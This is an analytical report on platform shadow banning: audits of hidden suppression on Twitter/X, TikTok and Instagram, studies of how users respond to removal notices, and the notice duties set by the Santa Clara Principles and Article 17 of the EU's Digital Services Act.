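Kojah and colleagues studied the effects of suspected shadow bans through diaries and interviews with eight creators, who were women, pole dancers, plus-size, LGBTQIA+ or several of these. The creators did unpaid work to cope, including emotional work and helping one another across platforms, but it did not give them a secure income. A diary can record this work as it happens, which makes it more reliable than memory, but eight people chosen for their marginalised identities cannot show how common the losses are. The study documents the work and worry directly,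 but the link between shadow bans and lost income is mostly the creators' own inference.

Distrust is the effect with the widest support. In *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, CDT's research director, Thakur, reports that people who believed they were shadow banned often felt persecuted by social media companies and gaslit by their denials. Nicholas interviewed two dozen people who thought a platform had shadow banned them or who worked with such people. He repeatedly heard that they felt isolated, and targeted as if by a "mysterious cabal" for breaking a rule they had not known about. In the survey, however, 81% of users thought shadow banning could be justified in some cases.

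It is less clear whether suspected shadow bans cause the distrust. People who already distrust a platform are probably quicker to read a poor result as suppression. Nicholas notes that many conservatives believed Twitter was suppressing them before the 2018 dispute over its search box. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether distrust or suspicion came first, and each may increase the other.

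Many people also believe that platforms target their group. In the CDT survey, 39% of those who thought they were shadow banned blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues. Men, Republicans, Hispanic people and people who were not cisgender were disproportionately likely to believe they had been shadow banned.

The evidence of targeting is stronger for some groups than for others. A May 2025 Tech Policy Press review of research found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives too heavily. There is better evidence that TikTok once suppressed people for how they looked. In 2020, The Intercept reported on internal documents instructing moderators to keep videos of people with "ugly facial looks" or an "abnormal body shape" out of recommendations. TikTok says it has retired those rules. Automated moderators can also unintentionally affect one group more than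 another, as the higher toxicity scores for African-American English show.

### How often the suspicion is right

The main objection to users' reports is that many supposed shadow bans are ordinary falls in reach. The strongest support for this comes from Reddit, where users can check. On a little-known forum, r/ShadowBan, a bot tells anyone who posts whether Reddit has shadow banned their account and which of their recent posts are gone. Suchow and colleagues treated each post on the forum as a suspected shadow ban and counted 94,173 posts from 52,539 users over a decade. Only 3.4% came from accounts that Reddit had shadow banned.

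The researchers also asked 500 Reddit users what had made them suspicious. The most common symptom, mentioned by 16%, was less engagement than they expected. Another 5.5% pointed to something controversial or antagonistic they had written. Only 2.7% said their profile had been invisible to another person or in a private browser window, although this is the most informative symptom of a complete ban. Some users had mistaken technical faults for a shadow ban.

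The 3.4% figure understates how often users were right to suspect suppression. Reddit also removes individual posts without telling the people who wrote them, so a user whose account was in good standing could still have lost posts. In the survey, 10.6% of users had become suspicious because they noticed that a post was gone. The figure also leaves out banned users who never suspected a ban. And it covers only complete bans, which a bot can detect far more easily than a lower ranking on Instagram or TikTok.

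Comparing survey results with measurements does not give a general error rate either. Nicholas compares the one in 25 US Twitter users who believed they were shadow banned with an estimate by Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan that about one in 40 Twitter accounts was detectably shadow banned at any given time. But the survey covered US users over a whole year, while the estimate covers a sample of accounts at one moment. Even if the rates matched, the users who suspected a ban might not be the ones who had one.

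Users who suspect suppression are often wrong, but some suspicions that platforms dismissed turned out to be correct. Carolina Are, a social media researcher and pole-dancing instructor, documented how Instagram kept pole-dancing posts out of hashtag pages and recommendations. Instagram later apologised to pole dancers and admitted to a light form of suppression, according to Kojah and colleagues, including Are.

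When false suspicions are common, any one suspicion is less likely to be right, but that does not settle an individual case. Neither an author with falling views nor a sceptic can prove whether the platform intervened. The platform's own records could show whether it did, as they eventually did for Mekić. Since December 2022, Instagram has let users see in their account settings whether it has stopped recommending their posts or profile, so those who check no longer have to infer that restriction from their view counts.

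## How outside researchers test for hidden suppression

Instagram's account status page left out some penalties, such as a ban on commenting, according to *What to Do If You Think You've Been Shadowbanned on Instagram*, a guide from the US investigative newsroom The Markup. Researchers therefore run their own tests for hidden restrictions. They look users up from other accounts, compare a post's views with the number expected from its author's audience, or post matched material from accounts they control.

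### Looking users up from other accounts

Researchers can automate the check that users make from a second account and run it on millions of people. For *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. They counted an account as shadow banned if they found at least one of three restrictions:

- Suggestion ban: Twitter never suggests the account when people search for it or mention it.
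- Search ban: the account never appears in search results, even for its exact name.
- Ghost ban: other people see "This tweet is unavailable" in place of the user's tweets.

Like users' own checks, these tests miss posts that are ranked lower in people's feeds, so the researchers' count may be too low. It should not be too high, because every account or tweet they counted was missing at the time. The tests cannot show why an account or tweet was missing, since a bug, a spam filter and a deliberate political restriction would all look the same.

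Twitter had blamed bugs for apparent cases of hidden suppression, so the researchers tested whether a random bug could explain the pattern. They started from four groups of users and checked the networks of accounts that these users had interacted with. The share of banned accounts was 2.34% in the networks around random users, 1.97% around bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

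The bans were clustered, whereas a bug that struck at random would have spread them evenly. In one network of 703 accounts, the researchers found that 45%, or about 319, were banned. A random bug would have hit about 16, and the probability of it banning 319 or so by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. Users who had interacted with a banned account were also about four times as likely as the average user to be banned.

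These results rule out a bug that strikes users at random, but not every bug. A spam filter would also produce clusters, whether it was faulty or correctly caught a network of spammers, because accounts that behave alike often interact. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan could predict whether an account was banned from public profile data, such as how many images it had posted and how many accounts it followed. Their predictions were 81% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Bans therefore depended on what accounts were like or did, but the data cannot show whether Twitter intended the bans or had good reason for them.

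One round of checks also misses restrictions that come and go. *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) tested about 25,000 US accounts several times in 2020 and 2021 and found that shadow bans were fairly rare and more likely to affect accounts that behaved like bots. A later poster on the audit, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), puts the share of accounts banned at least once at 6.2%. This is higher than the French team's figures partly because each account had up to six chances to test positive and partly because the American audit also counted replies that Twitter had moved behind a "show more replies" prompt. Hashtags that triggered bans in 2020, including #BLM and #Pride, no longer did so in 2021.

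The argument over bugs is now mostly history, since X openly limits the reach of some posts.

### Why one low view count is not enough

Researchers who want to detect a lower ranking have to rely on indirect evidence such as view counts. Suppose an author's posts average 10,000 views and a new post about a strike gets 4,000. Suppose also that the platform restricted none of the author's previous 50 posts, and that 10 of them got 4,000 views or fewer. An unrestricted post then has a one in five chance of doing as badly as the new one, so the low count alone does not show that the platform restricted it.

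A comparison group can narrow down the cause. If the author's posts on other subjects also fell to 40% that week, the strike is probably not the reason. If similar accounts lost views on their strike posts but not on anything else, the subject probably is the reason, either because the platform may be demoting posts about strikes or because people may not want to read about them.

A difference in views is less likely to be due to chance if it recurs across many accounts. A researcher could recruit 20 unconnected accounts and have each publish two versions of a post, in random order, that differ only in whether they use the word "strike" or "dispute". If the word made no difference, the "strike" version would get fewer views on at least 15 of the 20 accounts only about 2% of the time. With a single account, it would get fewer views half the time, and the researcher would still have only one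 comparison even after recording the view counts every hour for a week.

If the "strike" version did worse on all 20 accounts, the researcher would know that the word reduced views, but not how. Viewers might have scrolled past that version, and the ranking system might then have shown it to fewer people. To show that the platform restricted the post, the researcher would need evidence that does not depend on viewers' choices, such as the post not appearing in an exact search or the platform's record that it had lowered the post's score.

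### View counts on X

In *Revealing The Secret Power* (2026), Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues divided each tweet's views by its author's follower count. They compared 1.8 million original tweets about military aid to Ukraine, posted in late 2022 and early 2023, and 7.2 million about the 2024 US election.

Tweets with links got far fewer views per follower than tweets without them. In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.246 for tweets without a link and 0.033 for tweets linking to a news outlet. In the election data, the medians were 0.056 and 0.012. The outlet's political leaning and reliability made much less difference.

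Galeazzi and colleagues think an algorithmic penalty on links is the likeliest explanation, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it without access to the algorithm. The pattern also fits a ranking system that has learned that people react less to posts that link to other sites. Differences between authors may contribute too. One very active account in the election data posted 38 tweets a day, 97.5% of them with links. Comparing each author's tweets with and without links would be a fairer test.

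The researchers found no systematic penalty on either political camp. In the election data, the typical Trump supporter got 0.049 views per follower and the typical opponent 0.048. The gaps between some individual accounts were much larger. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median of 0.084, against 0.007 for the Russian state outlet RT. Donald Trump had 0.132 and Kamala Harris 0.030.

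Galeazzi and colleagues see the gap between the two news outlets as strong evidence that Twitter reduced RT's visibility, because people who saw the outlets' tweets shared them at similar rates. But RT's figure would also be low if many of its followers had left Twitter or lived in countries that blocked RT. The comparison between Trump and Harris is even weaker evidence, because the two candidates differ in many ways besides how the platform treats them.

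Comparing accounts by views per follower can also make large accounts look suppressed when they aren't. Ibrahim and Girmay found that TikTok views grew more slowly than follower counts. For videos about Trump, they estimated that an account with ten times as many followers gets only about 5.4 times as many views, or roughly half as many per follower, even without any restriction.

### Political videos on TikTok

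Ibrahim and Girmay's audit, published in July 2026, shows how easily a large dataset can produce a false finding of suppression. They followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of debates over US immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, they recorded the public counters on 2,753 videos every hour, collecting 556,946 readings.

When researchers treated every reading as a separate data point, much as some earlier audits had treated every post, the apparent gap in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos had a p-value below 10<sup>−140</sup>. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sides did not differ.) When they compared whole accounts, using one typical figure for each, the p-value rose to 0.81, which is no evidence of a gap. The account-level p-value for Trump was 0.71.

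The two analyses disagree because readings of the same video an hour apart are nearly identical. To show this, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real difference between the sides. The analysis of hourly readings still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, while the analysis of accounts did so about 4% of the time, close to the 5% expected from a sound test.

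The two sides were also poorly matched. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and most pro-Palestinian posts were in Arabic. Videos were typically added to the dataset within an hour of posting if they were pro-Palestinian, but 128 hours after posting if they were pro-Israel, by which point they had already had time to collect views.

The study of X has the same problem. Galeazzi and colleagues' statistical tests counted tweets separately even when they came from the same author, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty of the link penalty. The size of the gap and its appearance in two datasets collected more than a year apart are better evidence of the penalty.

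The TikTok audit could rule out only large differences, because it had 31 accounts posting about Trump and 25 about Israel and Palestine. If one account were picked at random from each side, a bias that made the favoured side's account do better about 75 times in 100 would be near the limit of what the audit could exclude. The audit could have missed a bias that did so only 65 times in 100. Only 11 accounts posted about immigration enforcement, too few to support any conclusion.

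A comparison between sides also cannot detect a restriction that affects both equally. If TikTok halved the reach of every video about Israel and Palestine, the two sides would still look alike.

### Posting from controlled accounts on Instagram

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the posts themselves. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters set up 70 new accounts in February 2024 and invented a hashtag, #markuptest, that nobody else was using. They then checked which of their posts appeared on the hashtag's page. Of 152 ordinary photos of subjects such as pets and plants, 148 appeared at least once.

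The reporters also posted photos of tanks, soldiers and destroyed buildings, nearly all from the Israel–Hamas war. None showed blood, casualties or people in distress. Only 9 of these 29 posts ever appeared on the page, compared with 158 of the 172 other posts. Instagram therefore kept these photos off the page at about 8.5 times the rate of the rest (69% versus 8%). It notified none of the accounts.

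The accounts' reputation cannot explain this gap, because the same accounts posted both kinds of photo. In the first week, 6 of their 19 war photos appeared, compared with 36 of their 38 other posts. About half of the accounts followed Israeli sources and the rest followed Palestinian ones, but the reporters found no difference in how visible the two groups' everyday photos were. They also found no evidence that Instagram hid an account's posts because the account had broken rules before or used banned hashtags.

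The experiment does not rule out a filter against copied images. The war photos were already publicly available, and the reporters reused them in a second round. Posting equally well-circulated photos of other subjects would have tested this. The reporters also ran several experiments on the same hashtag, often from the same devices, so Instagram could have linked the accounts and treated them as a group. For this reason, they did not calculate statistical significance. Instagram may also treat new accounts more strictly than established ones.

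The comment test gave a more direct result. The reporters posted ten comments that resembled spam, such as "Like this comment to get more followers". Eight were visible to the account that wrote them but to no other logged-in account, and Instagram sent no notice. The reporters could still see the hidden comments when they opened the same pages in a browser without logging in, so a user who checked only that way would have wrongly concluded that everyone could see them.

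Meta declined to explain its treatment of the war photos and denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice, according to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024). The article also cites an October 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Meta had temporarily lowered its threshold for hiding hostile speech from 80% certainty to 40% for parts of the Middle East. An audit run from another region could miss such a change.

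Other journalists and researchers have since used the experiment as a guide, according to The Markup (2025). The original results come from before Meta replaced much of its human review with language models, so they cannot show how Instagram treats war photos now.

### Limits on testing from outside

Platforms can behave inconsistently even during a short study, so a single check can mislead researchers. The Markup's reporters checked #markuptest several times a day and sometimes saw more than half of the posts, sometimes less than a third, for no reason they could identify. The hashtag returned no results on some accounts but could be browsed normally on others.

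Ibrahim and Girmay avoided the problem of personalised feeds by reading TikTok's public view counters, which are the same for everyone. But view counts depend on both the platform's choices and viewers' choices, and the researchers note that only the platform's internal records can separate the two.

Outside researchers mostly can't get those records, and even public data has become harder to collect. Twitter ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Galeazzi and colleagues had to rely on tweets that other researchers had already collected, including an election dataset gathered with a custom scraper that may have broken X's terms of service. Instagram temporarily suspended the account that The Markup used to collect data.

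### Data access under the DSA

The DSA gives researchers two legal routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), national regulators decide who qualifies for access to non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS suggested that non-public data might include records of how platforms flag potentially problematic content.

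Researchers have not yet obtained any non-public data by applying to regulators for access. Applications opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said the process was improving as guidance developed. But in mid-September 2026, Weller reported that regulators had still not approved any applications.

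*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team's rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the portal opened and waited almost four months for an answer from the Irish regulator. The application failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests. Two members had taken part in a pilot that discussed these procedures in detail.

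Access to public data has progressed somewhat further, and the Commission has enforced platforms' duty to provide it, including by fining X. Even so, Weller described platforms' application procedures as inconsistent and sometimes unresponsive, and said platforms disagreed about which data counts as public. The DSA also requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these highly superficial, so researchers who want non-public data often have to guess which records exist.

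## What happens when authors are told, and the case for secrecy

Platforms could spare users and researchers much of this guesswork by telling authors about every restriction. The main argument against this is that notices also help spammers and manipulators learn what a filter catches. Studies of Facebook and Reddit suggest that ordinary users break fewer rules after a platform removes one of their posts and tells them, but the effect of the notice is hard to separate from that of the removal.

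### How secrecy helps a platform

A spammer can treat each notice as a test result. Suppose a filter restricts any account that exceeds an hourly message limit somewhere between 1 and 1,024. A spammer who gets a notice after each restriction can start in the middle, halve the range each time, and find the exact limit in ten tests. Without notices, the spammer needs another way to learn whether each test triggered a restriction, and may meanwhile send thousands of messages that nobody sees.

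Nicholas makes the case for secrecy in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*. One of his examples is a Russian disinformation network that shares its own posts to get them recommended while avoiding spam filters. Shadow bans let platforms suppress such posts without giving the people behind them "a playbook for how to evade detection next time". If a platform told the operators it had caught one account, they could change the others before the platform found them.

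Secrecy discourages banned users from opening new accounts, and it may also lead them to give up. *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* (Hojati and Nault, 2025) quotes an early description of the method by Michael Pryor, co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, who said that hidden users "get silenced and eventually just go away".

Notices also cost money, mostly because they lead to disputes. The invented platform described earlier restricted 1,395,000 posts. If 5% of the authors appealed and each appeal took five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 5,800 hours. Hojati and Nault list fewer appeals and less backlash among the benefits of shadow banning. They add that it gives platforms the flexibility to act without an explicit policy, but this also means authors can lose their audience without breaking any published rule.

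### An economic model of shadow banning

Hojati and Nault also built a mathematical model of when shadow banning pays. Its users range evenly from 0 (the mildest) to 1 (the most extreme). A user at point *x* gains α*x* from posting, so extreme users enjoy posting most, and gains a fixed amount *v* from reading. Users dislike reading posts more extreme than their own. If the platform does not moderate, a user's total benefit is

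U(x) = αx + v − (1 − x²)/2

where the last term adds up the displeasure caused by all the posts between *x* and 1. People join if they expect a positive benefit, and the platform earns the same advertising income from each of them.

The platform can set a threshold and moderate every post above it. If it removes these posts openly, their authors bear a cost *c*, which is larger than *v*, so they leave. If it shadow bans them, users don't know. They all assign the same probability to shadow banning and decide whether to join based on that belief. Mild users may join because the platform might be hiding extreme posts, and extreme users may stay because it might not be.

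The table shows the model's results for one of Hojati and Nault's examples, in which α is 0.3, *v* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3. In each case the platform chooses the threshold that attracts the most users.

| What the platform does | Share of people who join |
|---|---|
| No moderation | 47% |
| Open removal | 63% |
| Shadow banning, which users think 10% likely | 51% |
| Shadow banning, which users think 50% likely | 68% |
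| Shadow banning, which users think 90% likely | 63% |

Hojati and Nault's main result is that a platform that shadow-bans attracts more users and earns more than one that removes posts, as in the 50% row. They state that it never earns less if all users share the same belief about how likely shadow bans are, but under their own equations the 10% row is an exception. Users in that row hardly expect shadow bans, so they expect to see almost every extreme post, and many mild users stay away.

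Shadow banning can benefit the platform without benefiting its users. In Hojati and Nault's model, it never leaves users as a group better off than no moderation would, and it leaves them better off than open removal only if they think shadow banning is moderately likely. In a more realistic version of the model, where extreme users suspect shadow banning more than mild users do, it never leaves users better off than the alternatives.

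The model provides little evidence on whether notice improves behaviour, because it treats each user's extremeness as fixed, so nobody can learn from a mistake. Its main version also assumes perfect detection, so there are no false positives. When Hojati and Nault allowed for detection errors, they found that a platform would shadow ban only if its detection was accurate enough.

In *Posting in the Shadows* (Haskayne School of Business, 2025), Hojati compares mandatory disclosure to "requiring magicians to explain their tricks while performing them". She would still reserve shadow bans for cases such as bots and spam, and avoid them for political speech. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't come from the paper's model, in which users enjoy reading and posting, unlike bots.

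### Deletion and hiding on Facebook

The best evidence on how authors respond comes from Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. They studied 412 million comments that 1.3 million US adults made on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and sent the author a warning.

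The researchers compared comments scoring just above each threshold with comments scoring just below it. If the threshold were 0.80, a comment at 0.801 would be much like one at 0.799, so a sudden difference in what the commenters did next would probably be due to Facebook's action. The table gives the estimated changes per user for people with no recent violations. "Restricted comments" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

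| Facebook's action | Restricted comments, 7 days | Restricted comments, 28 days | All posts and comments, 7 days | All posts and comments, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a warning | −0.117* | −0.192* | −4.55* | −1.99 |
| Hiding | +0.007 | +0.032 | −0.57 | −0.35 |

\* Statistically significant.

Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 restricted comments in the following week and posted 13 times. Deletion with a warning therefore cut restricted comments by about half and posting by about a third. After four weeks, only the drop in restricted comments was still statistically significant. Hiding had no significant effect on either. The seven-day estimate for hiding was precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 0.01 restricted comments per user.

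The study cannot separate the effect of removal from the effect of notice, because every deletion came with a warning. Deleted comments also had higher scores than hidden ones, so their authors may have differed too. To isolate the effect of notice, Facebook would have had to delete some comments without a warning, or tell some authors that it had hidden theirs.

Facebook had already hidden many of the comments just below the deletion threshold, so deletion changed more for their authors than for most readers. This suggests that the warning mattered. But in threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced other people's later restricted comments by 0.88 per thread, although those people received no warning and saw no sign of the deletion. Either the deletion itself helped, or the warned authors stopped provoking others.

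Restricted comments could also have fallen because users got better at evading the classifier, as advocates of secrecy predict. A warned user might respell a threat so that the classifier misses it, and this would appear in the study as an improvement. So would a user's move to a new account, though the recovery in posting suggests that most people kept using their old one.

### Filtering on Nextdoor

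Nextdoor is a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users. Half the users in each trial had offensive content filtered out of what they saw, and the other half saw everything.

In the first trial, run in the US in 2022, Nextdoor filtered a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had scored it above a threshold. This was often too late, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. Eleven other measures, including visits, posts and offensive comments written, showed no significant effect.

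The second trial began in November 2023 and covered English-language users in four countries. Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost immediately after users wrote them, and filtered those that scored at least 0.70 for toxicity. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Only one of thirteen other measures changed significantly. The average toxicity of the comments people saw fell by 4.8% in the filtered group and 2.6% in the other group. People in the filtered group did not write significantly fewer offensive posts or comments.

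The trials could have missed some changes in offensive writing. Grüning and Katsaros calculated that the trials could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Offensive comments were so rare in the first trial, at about 0.012 per unfiltered user, that an effect of this size would be more than half the average.

Grüning and Katsaros think hiding failed to change behaviour because authors did not know about it, and they suggest notifying authors as well as filtering. Their trials do not test this explanation, because they randomised who saw a filtered feed. Whichever group an author was in, their offensive post was hidden from some readers and visible to others. The trials show that a platform can hide offensive posts without losing visits or activity, but not how authors respond when their posts are hidden or when they are told.

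### Explanations on Reddit

Reddit allows a closer comparison because its volunteer moderators explain some removals but not others. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these, 42% had not noticed the removal until the researchers contacted them. Removed posts still appeared on their authors' profile pages.

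Most of the users (60%) thought the removal was unfair, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair (a standardised association of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship) and slightly more likely to say they would post again (0.09). Users rated the removal as fairer when the explanation told them something new, but whether they thought a person or a bot had sent it made no significant difference.

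Users who had read the community's rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair, perhaps because they believed they had followed the rules. A notice that only links to the rules may therefore not help these users much.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts. Users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed, according to a review, *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025). Longer explanations had a stronger effect, and explanations from bots worked as well as those from people. But moderators chose which removals to explain, and they may have made more effort with users who seemed willing to learn.

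Later studies mostly agree. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu's analysis of more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 Reddit users. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines. Explanations may also affect people who see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared users of two large Reddit communities who had seen an explanation given to someone else with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one went on to post more.

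The largest of these studies, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an explanation's content may matter more than its length, which complicates the advice to write longer ones. It analysed 11.8 million removal messages sent between 2021 and 2025, and counted users as complying if they kept posting but stopped breaking rules. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially if the original post was harmful or illegal, while messages that gave causal reasons were associated with fewer.

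Users complied more often after messages from bots than after messages from human moderators. This may be partly because more than half of the bot messages concerned account problems, such as a new or unverified account, compared with about 15% of those from individual moderators. But compliance was also higher after bot messages within each type of violation. Everyone in the study received a message, so the results cannot show whether a message works better than silence. They do suggest that platforms can automate notices without making them less effective.

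### Where the argument for secrecy is strong and weak

Secrecy is easiest to justify when the target is automated spam. A bot cannot learn a community's norms, and its operator is likely to use a notice to evade the filter. Even then, secrecy mostly just delays evasion, because operators often control many accounts and can write a script to check whether their posts are visible, much as Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan did with 2.5 million Twitter profiles. Ordinary users may never think to check, so secrecy can hide a restriction from them more effectively than from spammers. If a platform ranks posts lower instead of hiding them, both groups will find the restriction harder to detect.

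The argument for secrecy is weaker for people who break rules deliberately but post as themselves. On Facebook, even users with a recent violation had 0.28 fewer restricted comments in the four weeks after a deletion, a warning and a one-day suspension. Some of these users will learn to evade the filter, and Zhou and colleagues found the least compliance among those who had posted harmful or illegal content. But silently hiding comments on Facebook had no measurable effect on repeat offenders.

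Secrecy keeps people who break a rule unknowingly from learning to follow it. In the Reddit survey, 73% of users had not expected moderators to remove their post. People who aren't told that they broke a rule may break it again, and the platform then has to find and restrict each new post.

Secrecy doesn't protect a platform against authors who broke no rule, because they have nothing to evade. X gained nothing by hiding its restriction from Mekić, and a notice would have let him point out the mistake on the first day. On the invented platform, about 35% of restrictions were mistakes like this. Some of the money a platform saves on disputes therefore comes from leaving its own errors uncorrected. Secrecy may also reduce trust in platforms, since users who suspect shadow bans report distrust.

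Platforms cannot reliably tell spam bots from real people. Suppose a platform flags 10,000 accounts as spam bots and is right about 98% of them. Notifying every account would alert the operators of 9,800 bots, while notifying none would leave 200 real people suppressed without their knowledge.

### Options between silence and full notice

If a platform delayed its notices by a week, a spammer who needed ten tests in a row to find the message limit would take ten weeks. But a spammer with 1,024 accounts could test every possible limit at once and find it in a week. Delay also hurts authors, because posts about news or elections lose most of their value within days. X lifted its restriction on Mekić after five days, so a notice sent after a week would have come too late for him to challenge the restriction while it was in place.

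Alternatively, the platform could send a prompt notice that names the post, the restriction and the rule, but withholds the score, the threshold and any signals from the author's device or network. Withholding these details would not stop the spammer in the earlier example, who only needs to know whether each test led to a restriction. It would better protect a filter that combines many signals, because a spammer would not know which one to change.

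For most authors, this is better than delay. If X had told Mekić which post it had flagged and under which policy, he could have explained, without knowing how the detection system worked, that he was criticising a proposed law. The notice still has to be specific, since the Reddit users valued explanations from which they learned something new.

A third option is to notify everyone except spammers, and EU law contains an exemption of this kind. This keeps secrecy where the argument for it is strongest, but it gives platforms a reason to define spam broadly. Nicholas objects that platforms already shadow ban people who are not trying to exploit their systems or evade moderation. Platforms are also likely to mistake some real people for spammers, since a real person could easily write comments like the ones Instagram hid in The Markup's test of spam-like comments.

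Platforms could combine the last two options by promptly notifying most authors without revealing the trigger, and withholding notice only for suspected spam. They could also limit how long they withhold notice, so that a real person wrongly flagged as a bot would eventually find out. Hojati and Nault recommend periodic outside audits of moderation systems' accuracy, and these could cover the accounts that get no notice. If 200 of 10,000 suspected bots were real people, a random sample of 500 would include about ten of them, enough to alert the auditors even if none of the 200 ever complained.

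## What a notice must say

A prompt notice is of little use if the author cannot tell which post it concerns or what was wrong with it. In 2018, civil-society groups published a standard for what notices should contain, and the DSA now requires platforms in the EU to give similar information, including when they only reduce a post's reach. In 2024, the US Supreme Court considered two state laws with comparable duties but did not decide whether they violate the platforms' own right to free speech.

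### The Santa Clara Principles

The Santa Clara Principles are a voluntary standard from human rights organisations, advocates and academics. Under the 2018 version, platforms should publish figures on moderation, notify users and offer appeals, but only for removed posts and suspended accounts. A platform could therefore comply fully without telling anyone about a demotion. Participants in a later consultation asked for a broader scope, according to the *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group.

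The 2021 revision counts "algorithmic downranking" as an action that requires notice. It asks platforms to tell the author:

- which post is affected, for example through a link or an excerpt
- which specific clause of the rules it broke
- how the platform found it, such as through a user's report or automated detection
- whether a government was involved, and which one
- how to appeal, and by when.

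The notice should be in the language of the post or of the user's settings, and the user should be able to read it even after losing the account. Platforms may make exceptions for cases such as spam, phishing and malware if they list those exceptions in their published rules.

Under the Principles, platforms should tell users when software made or assisted a decision, and give them a "high level understanding" of how it decides. Platforms should automate removals only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the system's accuracy. The Principles set no threshold, so each platform can decide how much confidence is enough.

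The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* lists twelve platforms that endorsed the standard: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. It says very few of them kept their commitments. The platforms endorsed the 2018 version, so their endorsement does not show that they agreed to disclose reduced reach. Twitter, by then renamed X, silently restricted Mekić in 2023.

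### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the DSA makes notice a legal duty for every service that stores users' posts, whatever its size. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text. A platform owes the author a statement of reasons if it does any of the following because it considers a post illegal or contrary to its terms:

- restricts the visibility of specific posts, which includes removing them, blocking access to them and demoting them
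- stops or restricts payments
- suspends or ends all or part of the service
- suspends or closes the account.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only removals, as Leerssen recounts. Amendments then extended it to demotion and the other measures.

The statement is due by the date the restriction takes effect, "regardless of why or how it was imposed". A platform therefore cannot delay notices by a week to slow down spammers, and it must provide the same statement whether a person or a model made the decision. The duty applies only if the platform has the author's electronic contact details. Restrictions ordered by public authorities fall under separate rules.

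The table lists the required contents and what they would have meant for Mekić's post.

| Element | What the statement must give | In Mekić's case |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The measure and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | Exclusion from search, mention suggestions and strangers' timelines |
| Facts | The facts the platform relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post | The post of 11 October 2023, which X's own system had found |
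| Automation | Any use of software to find the post or to decide on it | An automated system flagged the post |
| Ground | The law or rule, and why the post breaks it | The policy against child abuse, and why a post about a proposed law seemed to breach it |
| Redress | How to complain to the platform, go to a dispute body or go to court | The routes open to him |

Article 17's rule on automation distinguishes between using it to find a post and using it to decide what to do with the post. If a classifier flags a post and a person then restricts it, the statement should mention the classifier. But Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to name the type of system or give its score. A platform could write "We used automated means" whether it used a list of banned words or a language model, although the two make different mistakes and an author might argue against them differently.

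The Santa Clara Principles call for a notice to cite the specific clause that a post breaks. The rule on grounds also requires the platform to explain why the post breaks that clause, so a link to the terms is not enough. In general, the statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and allow the author to use the appeal routes effectively. A simple test is whether the author could write a relevant appeal after reading only the statement and the post.

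The platform names the person who reported a post only when strictly necessary. For example, an author accused of infringing copyright may need to know who claims to own the work, but one accused of posting nudity can usually respond without knowing who complained.

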